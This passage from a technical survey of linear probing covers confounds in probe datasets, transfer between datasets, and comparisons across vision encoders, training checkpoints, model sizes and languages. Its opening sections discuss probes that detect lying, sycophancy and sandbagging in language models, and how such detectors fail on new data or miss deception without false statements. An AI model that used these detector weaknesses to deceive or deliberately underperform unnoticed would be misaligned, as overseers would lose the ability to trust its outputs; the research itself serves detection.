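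Three of the five kinds of probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. The best probe reached 0.992 on AI Liar, a dataset where the honest and deceptive answers also have identical wording and only the preceding situation differs. The best probe on Roleplaying, where the situation stays the same and the answer changes, reached only 0.706. The paper reports that a similar probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Model size may explain the difference, though the two studies weren't a controlled comparison of sizes.

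A balanced design can still leave a strong shortcut. The same paper trained probes for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the model agreed with a true claim, so a probe that only detected agreement would confuse those examples with sycophantic ones. It would still have an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The best probe scored 0.976 on data like its training data and 0.879 on new examples about arithmetic. If the arithmetic data contain a similar share of true claims, 0.879 is barely better than the score of a probe that only detects agreement. The paper acknowledges that it didn't check for this shortcut. One way to check would be to compute the AUROC using only replies that agree with the user.

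As the earlier case of nearly identical texts showed, matched pairs also require grouped splits, which keep related examples together in either the training or the test data. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, used 355 pairs of images, each showing the same construction site with a worker near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other. Zhou kept each pair together so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the scene. Probes that distinguished near from far still had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91 in two vision-language models. However, grouping doesn't remove a confound present throughout the dataset.

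The source of the training text can also be a confound. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog raises the hypothesis that lie detectors transfer poorly because they learn from lies that the tested model didn't write. The model didn't write the truncated facts in the matched pairs either. Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) cites them for the finding that probes that score well on familiar data are sometimes unreliable on new data.

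### A bad probe or no common direction

When a probe fails on new data, another direction may still work on both datasets, as in the Paris example. A transfer table, with one row per training set and one column per test set, helps to investigate this. If a probe trained directly on the new data also fails, the property may not be linearly decodable there. If it succeeds, the information is present, but it is still unclear whether the two datasets share a direction.

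A probe trained on two datasets can work on both even if they have no feature in common. Suppose the label appears only in an activation's first entry in dataset A and only in its second entry in dataset B. A probe with the weights (1, 1) works on both. A third dataset, left out of training, is a better test of whether the probe has found a shared feature. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) plans such tests for lie detection, scoring each probe on up to three kinds of lie that weren't in its training data. Only one of its four models has data for all three, so average transfer scores won't be directly comparable across models.

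Yoo and Skapars looked for a shared deception direction in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The model reports on its trading in one insider-trading dataset and answers a question about that trading in the other. Probes trained on the new datasets reached AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to detect deception in them.

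They then restricted the role-playing probe to a few of the 100 main directions of variation (principal components) in its training data, which they chose in two ways. A greedy search repeatedly added the direction that most improved the score on labeled examples from the new dataset. The other method, which required no data from the new datasets, had a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each direction and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere.

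| New dataset | All directions | Chosen by language model | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The greedy results show that the training data contained directions that transfer well, and that the ordinary probe didn't rely on them. Choosing the directions with the largest weights in the role-playing probe didn't help. The language model's choices recovered 78% of the greedy improvement for insider-trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging.

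This is evidence that the probe was bad, but not that deception has a single direction. The greedy search used labels from each new dataset, and when it had all of them, it chose a different set of 7 to 14 directions for each dataset. Only five directions appeared in more than one set. Yoo and Skapars also studied only one model and one training dataset, and didn't test whether the model uses these directions.

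For language proficiency, a common direction is less likely, because probes trained on eight collections still did poorly on the ninth. But the labels may not be comparable. Some collections averaged the ratings of several judges, while another used the course a student was attending. If "B1" means something different in each collection, probes would transfer imperfectly even if the model represented proficiency perfectly.

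Deception also covers different behaviors, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at specific kinds of deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A perfect truth probe would miss this kind of deception because the answer contains no falsehood.

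## Comparing vision encoders, checkpoints, model sizes and languages

Researchers also use probes to compare networks, for example to find out which of two image encoders is better, how early in training a language model learns grammar, or whether a multilingual model represents Italian the same way as English. Belinkov's notation makes explicit that a score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network. A comparison between networks is therefore informative only if the probe and the data are effectively the same for both. This is hard to achieve because networks differ in how many values they give the probe, how large those values are, and how they split text into tokens.

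### What to hold fixed

For a fair comparison, both probes need the same examples, annotation scheme and split into training and test data. The amount of tuning also matters, because taking the best score from 48 layers inflates it more than taking the best from 24, unless the researcher chooses the layers on validation data.

Using the same weight penalty for every network looks fair but often isn't. Suppose a property y has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each network stores it in a single entry, h = c·y, with its own scale c. A linear probe that minimizes the average squared error plus λw² chooses w = c/(c² + λ), and its score is

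R² = 1 − (λ / (c² + λ))²

With λ = 1, R² is 0.75 for c = 1 and 0.02 for c = 0.1, although both activations determine y exactly. This is why a better-chosen penalty doubled the R² of the untrained vision transformer that Kutluozen and colleagues tested. Its activations varied less than the trained network's, so the fixed penalty had lowered its probe's R² more. Dividing every entry by its standard deviation helps in simple cases, but tuning the penalty separately for each network is safer because a property can also lie along a low-variance direction that spans many entries.

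Tokenization can change a score even if two probes make the same mistakes. Suppose 90 of 100 words are common and form one token each, while 10 rare words split into four tokens each. A probe that labels every common word correctly and every rare word incorrectly is 90% accurate by word but only 69% accurate by token. Scoring whole words solves this problem, but the researcher then has to pick one piece of each word or pool the pieces. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023) compared several options for XLM-R, a variant of RoBERTa trained on 100 languages. For parts of speech, any single choice would have favored English, Italian or Greek. The researchers settled on the maximum over the pieces at layer 9 for English, the first piece at layer 9 for Italian and the average at layer 12 for Greek.

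### Width and model size

A probe on a wider network has more weights, so it can memorize more training examples. Testing on held-out data reveals this memorization, but greater width can also raise held-out scores.

Suppose the input is a number a, and each neuron of an untrained layer computes either max(0, a) or max(0, −a), with equal probability. The two functions add up to the absolute value |a|, so a linear probe can predict |a| perfectly if the layer contains both kinds of neuron. The probability of this is 1 − 2^(1−n) for n neurons, or 50% for two neurons and 99.8% for ten. A probe is therefore more likely to succeed on a wider layer, even though the layer hasn't been trained.

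Kutluozen and colleagues prove a general version for random features. To predict k targets with a total mean squared error of at most ε, and a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

d = k K² B² / (εδ)

random features, where K is the largest size a feature can have and B measures how complicated the targets are as functions of the input. Doubling the width halves the error that the theorem guarantees. The theorem says that suitable probe weights exist, and finding them still takes enough labels, so a wider network can also score lower when labels are scarce.

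The most direct way to control for width is to probe a randomly initialized copy of each model and compare the models' gains over those baselines. A researcher can also reduce all activations to the same number of principal components, though this may discard a property that accounts for little of the variance.

Few claims about size have been checked in these ways. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes located places slightly better on Llama 2 70B than on the 7B model, but the larger model's activations have twice as many entries (8,192 compared with 4,096), so some of the gain may come from width alone. In vision, Kutluozen and colleagues compared a small and a large DINOv3 model. From the small model to the large one, the R² for object positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of the activations' variance that the positions accounted for fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The larger model may have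 learned more about positions and even more about everything else, or the probe may have done better only because it had more entries to use. Measuring how the gap between trained and random networks changes with width would help to decide between these explanations, but Kutluozen and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Linear evaluation of vision encoders

In computer vision, a linear probe is a standard benchmark for encoders trained without labels. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes one vector for each of the roughly 1.28 million training images in ImageNet, and trains a single linear layer to sort the vectors into 1,000 classes. The score is the layer's accuracy on 50,000 other images. Alain and Bengio, by contrast, had probed a network trained on these same labels. The purpose also differs, because researchers use the benchmark score to measure the encoder's general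 quality rather than as evidence about one property.

The protocol suits some training methods better than others. Contrastive methods train an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image, such as different crops, and dissimilar vectors to different images. DINOv3 and its predecessors use self-distillation, in which the encoder learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that sees another crop. Both methods push the encoder to discard details that differ between crops and keep what the crops share, which is often the kind of object. Accuracy has risen considerably from the early contrastive encoders to DINOv3. But the encoders and their training sets have also grown, so the rise doesn't measure progress in training methods alone.

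Masked autoencoders instead hide most of an image's patches and train an encoder and a decoder together to reconstruct the missing pixels. Reconstruction requires colors, textures and exact positions, which help little in identifying the image's class. The decoder also has several nonlinear layers, so training does not favor encoder outputs that make classes linearly separable. Saurez and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale in their modular-division experiment, where a network with a nonlinear final part kept information in a form that a linear probe mostly could not detect.

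Masked autoencoders score low with a linear probe and high after fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the encoder's own weights, and a few adjusted layers can turn existing features into linearly separable classes. For example, if a class depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, two additional neurons are enough to make it linearly separable. The linear score therefore measures how separable the encoder has already made the classes, while fine-tuning tests how good a starting point the encoder is for more training.

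Nearest-neighbor evaluation requires no training. It finds the training images whose vectors are closest to the test image's and predicts the most common class among them. A linear probe can give irrelevant entries a weight of zero, but in a nearest-neighbor search every entry affects the distance. Consider an encoder that stores one of two classes as 1 or −1 in a single entry, next to 700 unrelated entries that are also 1 or −1. The unrelated entries contribute 1,400 to the squared distance between two images on average, with a standard deviation of 53, while a difference in class adds only 4. A linear probe can classify every image correctly here, but a nearest-neighbor search does hardly better than guessing. A second encoder with only the class entry, wrong for 10% of images, would get 90% by either method, so the two methods would rank the encoders in opposite orders.

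A vision transformer computes a vector for every image patch, plus a summary vector called the class token. The standard linear probe reads the class token or an average of the patch vectors, while an attention probe learns which patches to weight most. This should help encoders that leave information in individual patches, which a masked autoencoder's training encourages. However, the additional weights also let the probe learn more of the task itself.

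Probe scores can depend heavily on which vector is used. When Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3 for positions in drawn scenes, the class token gave an overall R² of 0.88 and the patch average 0.82. But the patch average was better for the small animals (0.91 to 0.87) and much worse for the larger human figures (0.77 to 0.89), so a benchmark with mostly small objects would have favored the patch average. There is therefore no reason to expect linear, nearest-neighbor, attention-based and fine-tuned scores to rank encoders the same way, and a score is most useful when the evaluation resembles how the encoder will be used.

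### Which properties appear first in training

Comparing checkpoints of one network avoids several of these problems, because the width, the tokenizer and the number of layers stay the same. For *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained the base version of RoBERTa for a million steps, saved about 62 checkpoints and ran five collections of tests on each. Only one collection used trained probes, while the other four tested the model's own output, for example by having it fill in a missing word. The table shows how much of the training the model needed to reach 97% of its best score at any checkpoint.

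| Kind of knowledge | Method | Share of training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, phrases, syntactic links | Linear probes | 20% |
| Agreement and other grammatical rules | Model scores a correct and an incorrect sentence | 36% |
| Facts and common sense | Model fills in a word or compares sentences | Over half for most tests |
| Reasoning | Model picks a word from a short list | Mostly not learned |

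Liu and colleagues conclude that language models acquire linguistic knowledge quickly, and facts and common sense more slowly. The order was the same when they trained the models on Wikipedia, news or stories alone, and on smaller or larger amounts of text.

The 97% measure exaggerates the differences somewhat because it favors tests with a high starting score. A score that rises from 60 to 95 reaches 97% of its maximum after 92% of its improvement, while one that starts at zero needs 97% of its improvement. Starting scores can't explain the whole order, though. Most of the common-sense tests compare sentences, as the grammatical ones do, and should start near a similar chance level, but the model took longer to learn them.

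A more serious problem is that the probes tested whether grammar was decodable, whereas the factual tests required the model to state the fact. The model's activations might have encoded facts well before the model could state them, so the results don't establish that facts become decodable later than parts of speech.

Trained probes can also hide differences between networks. Changing the type of training text affected the linear probes' scores less than it affected the tests of grammatical output, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the probes' additional training. In a pilot study, nonlinear probes scored much higher than linear ones even on the untrained network. In some cases they were already close to their highest score, so they would have shown almost no learning even though the model's performance after fine-tuning improved during training.

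### Subspaces that keep shifting

A representation can keep changing after its probing score has stabilized. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) trained 2,610 linear probes on 290 checkpoints from five copies of BERT, for nine tasks from part-of-speech tagging to question answering. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of two million. By step 10,000, scores for parts of speech and topics were within 10% of their final values. Scores for syntactic relations and coreference took about 100,000 steps to get that close, and scores for names of people and organizations kept rising after that, probably because the model had to encounter more of these names.

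Some F-scores on the untrained networks were above 60%, so Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured codelength and divided it by the codelength for the untrained network. For parts of speech, this ratio kept falling after the F-score had leveled off, which means later training made the labels easier to extract even though the probe predicted few more of them correctly.

They then treated each probe as a description of the subspace that holds the relevant information. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. If each probe has only one direction, there is one angle, the ordinary angle between the two directions. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, so they are about 53° apart.

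The subspaces moved by about 45° between consecutive checkpoints during the steep rise, and still moved by 5° to 20° at the end of training. A probe trained on one checkpoint may therefore work less well on a later one, and erasing the property with that probe may leave some of the information behind. Some of the movement may come from the probes. If an activation stores a property twice, two probes trained on the same network can settle on different combinations of the copies.

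The angles between probes were above 80° for copies of BERT with different random seeds, and about 60° for copies that shared their starting weights but saw slightly different text. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues infer that the starting weights affect representations more than small differences in data do. The angles are weak evidence for this, because the entries in the representations of two separately initialized networks have no common order. If network B were identical to network A except that two entries had swapped places throughout, both would compute the same function, but a probe direction of (1, 0) in A would become (0, 1) in B, 90° away. Angles are meaningful within one network, or between networks that a researcher has first aligned.

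The depth at which probes found information varied little across seeds. Early in training, all tasks relied on the lower half of the network. They separated gradually, and by about step 500,000 topics were in lower layers and sentiment and inference in higher ones. The order of layers behind the claim that BERT works like a pipeline thus appears late in training.

### What a probe reads and what the model reports

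In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a model's answers over the course of training. They wanted to know how much it means when a language model correctly reports a change in its own activations. They used OLMo 3, whose developers publish weights from every stage of training. As the model read nine numbered sentences, the researchers added the same vector to the activation of every token in one of them. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered and counted the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest score as its answer. A linear probe predicted the altered sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

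The table shows percent accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter model. The added vector was four times as long as a typical activation. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

A probe could decode the information almost perfectly long before the model could report it. Even when the model's weights were still random, the probe was 37.2% accurate, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Separate tests used untrained networks, a prompt without a question and a vector twice as long. In these, a probe could still identify the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens. Attention evidently spreads a trace of the change through the text even without training. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a correct report needn't involve a general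 ability to inspect internal computation, since a simple weighted sum can find the answer.

The early gap is probably not only a gap in self-knowledge. The probe learned from 288 labeled examples, while the model received none and had to understand the question, which a model at the start of training may be unable to do. The researchers also chose the layer and strength of the change to suit the released model's answers, and the same settings may suit earlier checkpoints less well. The layer matters, because the released model's accuracy was only 37.7% when they made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The probe's high accuracy also doesn't show that the model's later answers use the same trace.

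### Training on one language and testing on another

Researchers can compare languages within a single network by training a probe on activations from one language and testing it on another. If the probe works on the second language, the network encodes the property in a similar way in both. The comparison requires labels that mean the same thing in each language. This was doubtful for the learner corpora, whose grading standards varied with the language, but is more plausible for treebanks that follow the Universal Dependencies scheme.

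*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* applied this test to structural probes, which recover syntax trees from distances between activations. The network was a BERT model trained on text in 104 languages. The table gives UUAS, the percentage of correct links, for 5 of the 11 languages tested and the average of all 11. The baseline is the better of linking each word to the next and probing the same network with random weights above the word embeddings.

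| Test language | Baseline | Trained on the same language | Trained on the ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| Spanish | 55.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| Latvian | 53.0 | 77.1 | 73.7 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 66.3 | 51.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 54.9 | 76.8 | 70.4 |

On average, probes trained without data from the test language achieved 70.5% of the improvement that a probe trained on that language achieved. The share was about 85% for Arabic and Latvian but only 32% for Chinese. The paper also reports the best single training language for each test language, but that language was chosen after the results were known, so the probes trained on all ten other languages are a fairer test.

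All of these probes read the same network, so the angles between their subspaces are meaningful. Probes also transferred better between languages whose subspaces were closer together, with an average rank correlation of 0.78. To check whether the probes had only learned word order, the researchers trained them on languages that put nearly all adjectives before the noun, such as German, or nearly all after it, such as Arabic, and tested them on French, which uses both orders. Probes from both groups were about two points better on adjectives that follow the noun, so the order in the training language hardly mattered.

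Shared vocabulary could explain part of the transfer. Multilingual BERT uses one set of word pieces for all languages, and names, numbers, loanwords and related words often produce the same pieces. A probe that learned how the activation of such a piece relates to its neighbors in Spanish could apply this in French without any shared representation of grammar. But the random-weight baseline kept the trained embeddings of the word pieces, so the embeddings alone don't explain the gain. The Arabic result also counts against a purely lexical explanation, because Farsi was the only other language in the study written in that script. The poor result for Chinese fits either explanation, since both its script and its grammar differ from those of most of the training languages. A cleaner test would use a network trained with no tokens shared between languages.

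### Shared neurons and grammatical features

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same neurons encode grammar in different languages. They covered 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, such as number, gender and tense. For each language and category, they used a probe to find the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer of each of three models, multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. They then counted how many of these neurons each pair of languages shared. To keep the probe from succeeding by memorizing words, they put all forms of a word in either the training data or the test data.

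On average, about 10 of the 50 neurons (20%) overlapped, roughly three times the 3.3 expected for two random sets of 50 out of 768. The overlap varied widely between grammatical categories. In multilingual BERT, 40% of the 666 language pairs overlapped significantly for number, compared with 10% for case and none for mood. Categories with more possible values tended to overlap less.

The larger XLM-R generally shared fewer neurons across languages than the smaller one. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that a small model has to reuse neurons because it has less capacity. The larger model's width complicates the comparison, because with 1,024 neurons per layer the overlap expected by chance falls to 4.9%. From the smaller to the larger model, the share of language pairs with significant overlap fell for 11 of the 14 categories, but rose from 51% to 74% for number and from 27% to 70% for parts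 of speech.

Overlapping neurons are weaker evidence of a shared representation than successful transfer. The probes for two languages could select the same neuron even if it has high values for plurals in one language and low values for plurals in the other. Overlap can also miss sharing, because if several neurons carry the same information, the two probes may select different ones. Shared vocabulary could also explain the pattern of overlap. Overlap was greater between closely related languages, which have more words in common, and for languages with more training text, which have more opportunities to borrow or mix words.

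Causal mediation analysis tests what neurons do by changing a neuron's value and measuring the effect on the output. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) used this method and found that neurons involved in subject-verb agreement are shared across languages in models that predict the next word. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that large models share representations of grammatical concepts even between languages of very different types (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025).

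Starace and colleagues averaged XLM-R's activations for all English words that a probe had labeled as nouns, subtracted this average from the activations of Italian nouns, and ran an Italian part-of-speech probe on the result. They did the same for the other parts of speech. When the English and Italian categories matched, the probe's accuracy fell by about 70% of its original value on average. The effect on Greek was similar but smaller, perhaps because Greek is less closely related to English.

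Subtracting an average activation also removes whatever all words have in common, which could lower accuracy on any category. But in the English model RoBERTa, subtracting the average for determiners lowered accuracy on nouns by only 2%, so removing this shared part doesn't seem to do much harm by itself. Starace and colleagues point to another possible explanation. Web text often mixes languages within a sentence, and a model may learn to treat English and Italian nouns alike because it has seen them in the same contexts. The shared representation would then come from mixed training data rather than a general ability to discover common grammar.

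### African languages

Most cross-lingual results come from languages with plenty of text. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, probed seven models for six languages: Swahili, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. Some were general multilingual models, and others had been trained additionally or exclusively on African languages. The probes had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted parts of speech, named entities and the topics of news articles.

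Training on a language clearly helped. In all but two cases, the best result for a language and task came from a model whose final training stage included that language. Nguni-XLMR, adapted to isiXhosa and three related languages, did best on isiXhosa. Model size had a less consistent effect. AfroLM, with 10 layers and 264 million parameters, had the highest part-of-speech selectivity for four of the six languages, ahead of models with 24 layers and twice as many parameters.

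Both exceptions involved Luganda, for which Nguni-XLMR did best despite having no Luganda in its training data. Luganda is a Bantu language, like Swahili and isiXhosa, so the model may have transferred what it had learned from related languages. Igbo had much lower part-of-speech selectivity, below zero in some layers, even though several models had trained on it. Aduah and Meyer attribute this to the scarcity of related languages in the training data.

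However, selectivity isn't directly comparable between languages, because the ceiling on control accuracy rises with the share of test words that also occur in the training data. Suppose that share is 90% in one language and 50% in another, guessing is right 20% of the time, and a probe is 85% accurate on the real task in both. The control ceilings are then 92% and 60%, so selectivity could be as low as −7 points in the first language but no lower than 25 in the second. IsiXhosa combines many prefixes and suffixes into long words, so exact repetition is rarer. If Igbo texts repeat words more often, part of the contrast between the two languages comes from the control task rather than the models.

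The baselines for the other tasks also differed. For named entities, Aduah and Meyer used the same architectures with random weights, which keeps width and tokenization fixed. For news topics, the baseline averaged the outputs of an untrained recurrent network over all words, while the probes on the language models read only the start token. In Luganda, some layers scored below this baseline. This could mean that the models encode little about the topics of Luganda news, or that the start token holds little of what they encode.
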